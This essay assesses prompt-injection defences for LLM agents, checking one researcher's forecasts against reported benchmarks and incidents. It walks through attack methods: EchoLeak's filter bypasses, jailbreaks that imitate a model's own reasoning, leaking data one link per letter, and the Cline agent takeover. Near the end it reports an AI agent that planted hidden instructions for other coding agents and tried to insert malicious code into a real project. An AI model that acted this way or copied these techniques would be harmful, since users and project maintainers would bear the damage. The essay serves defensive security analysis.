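The advice to the executives follows from what Capitella said on Practical AI in 2024. He argued that "which is the most secure LLM?" is the wrong question, because security depends on what the application lets the model access and do. An obvious objection is that some models resist injection much better than others, as both Rashidi's study and Reversec's early benchmark found.

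Anthropic's figures from May 2025, which Willison reproduced that month, show how far each side is right. Anthropic tried about 600 injection scenarios on three of its models, including attacks through web pages and email, and reported the share of attacks that it prevented:

| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 86% |
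| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 74% | 88% |

The safeguards improved each model's score by 14 to 18 points, while the best and worst models were never more than five points apart. The oldest model, Sonnet 3.7, did best without safeguards and Opus 4 did best with them, so which model was most secure depended on the setup, even within a single test. But these models all come from one company. A buyer choosing between developers may face a much wider gap and should take it into account.

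But a resistant model can't make up for an application that gives it too much power. In June 2026 Willison described how attackers had taken over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. Willison thought this hardly counted as prompt injection, since the attackers just asked for something the bot was able to do. A benchmark of injection resistance would probably have missed the problem, while asking Capitella's questions about what the model can do, and for whom, would have exposed it. The question "which LLM is secure?" is therefore better asked after the permissions are right.

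### Can training cover every input?

Capitella also doubts that developers can fully align current LLMs. The host of Practical AI asked in 2024 whether alignment and filtering would ever improve enough for people to stop worrying. Capitella said that it was better to hold an opinion that could be proved wrong than to say nobody knows, and then offered an estimate. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and can handle 100,000 of them at once. The number of possible sequences is then

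50,000<sup>100,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>469,897</sup>.

The number of possible token sequences has almost 470,000 digits, while the number of arrangements of a Rubik's cube, about 43 quintillion, has only 20. Developers align models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. People can rate answers to only a tiny fraction of the inputs a model might receive. Capitella concluded that reliable alignment would need a method that covered almost all possible inputs, and that nobody knows how a model will behave on inputs that aren't covered. Capitella told DeepSec that the problem was "possibly intractable", and suggested that jailbreaks and prompt injection result from weak reasoning, which some advance beyond current LLMs might fix.

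Capitella's arithmetic is right, but the same reasoning would imply that an LLM can't learn to write English, because its training text also covers a negligible fraction of the possible sequences. LLMs can answer new questions in good English because neural networks learn patterns that many inputs share, instead of storing a response to each one. A standard exercise is to train a small network to recognize handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. With 256 shades of grey there are about 10<sup>1,888</sup> possible images, but 60,000 examples are enough for the network to recognize more than 99% of new digits correctly. Nearly all of the sequences Capitella counts are also gibberish that no user would send.

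A narrower argument about attackers still holds. Even if a model performs well on ordinary inputs, an attacker can search for the ones on which it fails. Researchers have long been able to fool image classifiers with changes too small for a person to notice, and LLMs have a similar weakness. Applications mark which text comes from the developer, which from the user and which from the model's own reasoning. According to Willison's June 2026 summary of their research, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models rely more on the style of a text than on these markings. In one jailbreak, they followed a forbidden request with a few lines that imitated the model's own reasoning and claimed that the rules allowed the request. Across their tests, rewording such lines to sound less like a model, while keeping the meaning the same to a human reader, cut the average attack success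 rate from 61% to 10%. Training had evidently not taught these models to treat text according to its source.

Other results from 2026 are harder to reconcile with Capitella's pessimism. In 2024 they said that bigger and more capable models usually gave an attacker more ways to attack. Since then, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 has withstood the 6,000 emails of Irarrázaval's challenge. In tests that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The models were running in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action beforehand, so the result doesn't measure the effect of training alone. The attempts also drew on only 72 scenarios. Still, capability and resistance seem to have risen together, at least at Anthropic. No number of failed attacks can show whether alignment can ever be complete.

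### Controls outside the model

Capitella argued in 2025 that if nobody can make the model fully reliable, the application has to limit the damage. He used EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as an example. The security firm Aim Labs had reported it to Microsoft in January, and a fix was out by June, when Willison wrote about it. The attacker only had to send an email. If the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions in it and leak private data through an image's address, a method Google had blocked in Gemini. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but the email got past it by appearing to address the human recipient. A second filter blocked images and links to outside sites, but missed a less common way of writing them. Unlike the Gemini attack, EchoLeak didn't need the user to believe or click on anything.

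The defence Capitella recommended came from other people's research. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), by Luca Beurer-Kellner and ten co-authors, describes six patterns for building an agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action. Willison lists IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft among their organisations. Capitella wrote a small working application for each pattern and published the code.

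The strictest pattern is the action selector. The LLM reads the user's request and picks one action from a fixed list. It never sees the result of that action, and the user never sees any text the LLM has written. In Capitella's version, the LLM can't choose the details of the action either, so the worst an injection can do is make it pick the wrong item from a list the developers have approved. Capitella considers this design immune to any practical injection, which seems fair, but it greatly limits what the application can do. An action selector could open a user's mailbox on request, but it couldn't summarise an email, because the LLM would have to read the email and show the user text it had written.

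Other patterns let the LLM read untrusted text after the agent has committed to a plan. If a user asks an agent to send John a summary of their calendar, the LLM first writes a plan to read the calendar and then email John. An ordinary program holds it to that plan. A hostile calendar entry may cause the LLM to try to email someone else, but the program will block this because the plan fixed the recipient. A ReAct agent lacks this protection because it never commits to a plan.

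CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, extends this approach. One LLM turns the user's request into a short computer program before it has seen any untrusted data. When a step needs something from an email or a document, a second LLM with no tools extracts it. The system tracks where every piece of data came from and checks each tool call against a written policy before carrying it out. In the calendar example, a policy could stop the agent from emailing confidential entries to anyone outside the company, even though sending an email was part of the plan.

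Capitella built a simplified version that labels each piece of text with its source and refuses to put text from two untrusted sources into the same LLM call. Without that rule, a prompt could contain both a hostile email and a confidential calendar entry, and the email could get the LLM to reveal the entry. The rule is easy to enforce, but it would block a harmless request to compare documents from two untrusted sources.

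Fixing the plan leaves the contents open to attack. The agent will send the summary only to John, but a hostile calendar entry can still make the summary false. Hirschberg (2026), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents Against Prompt Injection*, points out that the original paper's own security analysis reports a remaining weakness in eight of its ten case studies. Attackers can no longer choose the action in those cases, but they can influence its details, such as the order of a ranking or the wording of a message. Hirschberg co-founded a security company that sells products, but the objection does not depend on them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, imply that defences must not only separate instructions from data but also stop untrusted data from passing as trusted data.

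Few products use the patterns. According to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, nobody has built a production-ready version of CaMeL, and no mainstream coding agent has adopted any of these designs. This is probably because people buy agents to handle tasks that nobody planned for, and the patterns work by ruling such tasks out.

Simpler controls outside the model have done better. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the network requests an injection could use to send data out but isn't designed to stop the injection itself. Willison praised it because the limits are ordinary program rules, which an attacker can't bypass with persuasive text. OpenAI's chief information security officer said it was meant for people at higher risk, since it removes some functions.

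Program rules can have gaps too. Anthropic had allowed Claude's web tool to open only addresses that the user had typed, addresses that a search had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul showed in July 2026 that the last exception could leak data. Paul's website got Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link per letter. Anthropic then removed the exception. EchoLeak's second filter failed similarly, because its developers had overlooked a case. Developers can close such gaps permanently, but nobody knows how to eliminate a model's general tendency to follow the wrong text.

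The evidence is less favorable to human approval, which WithSecure had called the gold standard for browser agents. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one of the permission requests with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands, so a model did far better than people at a job that Capitella and others had wanted people to do. Auto mode would still have missed 11%, though, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Later that August the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. Claude Code downloaded an archive and ran code that loaded a hostile file from inside it. As a reader pointed out to Willison, Claude had not followed any hostile instruction, so the attack doesn't contradict the 720 failures. But it shows why Rehberger and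 Willison want agents to run in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks they can reach whatever the model does.

### The forecasts in 2026

In 2024 Capitella told Practical AI that autonomous agents were the "unfulfilled yet" promise of LLMs, and told DeepSec that they were "but a promise" because of unsolved security problems. Capitella expected progress to come from many small improvements and a lot of engineering. Agents have since become products. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, collected more than 114,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub within about two months. Anthropic told Willison in 2026 that almost everyone at the company used Claude Code in auto mode, and in August made that mode the default for most subscribers. People adopted agents without waiting for the security problems to be solved, a possibility Capitella did not account for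 in the DeepSec remark.

Capitella's second forecast was about jailbreaks. The guess, made in 2024, was that within one or two years people would no longer care much whether someone could get an LLM to explain how to make a bomb or cook methamphetamine, but would still care whether an attacker could use an application to harm somebody else. Capitella knew that this view was unpopular. The guess was wrong, as the two years have passed and the concern has not faded. In May 2025 Anthropic was still testing whether its new models could help people make biological weapons, and had a partnership with the US nuclear security agency to assess nuclear risks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had to switch off the developers' filters against hacking to run its tests. Capitella's priorities were still sensible for a company that wants to protect its customers' mailboxes.

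In 2025 Capitella warned that giving LLMs free rein, such as full control of a browser, could create serious security risks. The closest match so far is an attack on Cline, a coding tool that used an AI agent with the ability to run commands to sort incoming bug reports. Adnan Khan found that an attacker could take over the agent by putting hostile text in a bug report's title, then steal the credentials for publishing new versions through storage that the agent shared with the release system. Cline was slow to respond to Khan, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version of the tool. Willison wrote in March 2026 that it installed OpenClaw on users' computers but did nothing worse. Capitella had demonstrated a similar attack in 2024, in which a stranger's GitHub issue led a browser agent to merge a backdoor.

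In a first-hand report, the UK AI Security Institute describes an injection attempt by an AI agent on the live internet. During a hacking test between 25 and 28 July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, which the institute had deliberately given internet access, mistook a real open-source project for part of the exercise. It tried to get malicious code into the project and hid instructions for other coding agents in a bug report there. A person spotted the malware and warned the maintainers, and the institute knows of no real harm.

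Neither incident was a disaster. Willison had predicted that coding agents would have a "challenger disaster" in 2026, a reference to the space shuttle lost in 1986. Willison noted in May that this had not yet happened, and in August still hoped the year would end without it.
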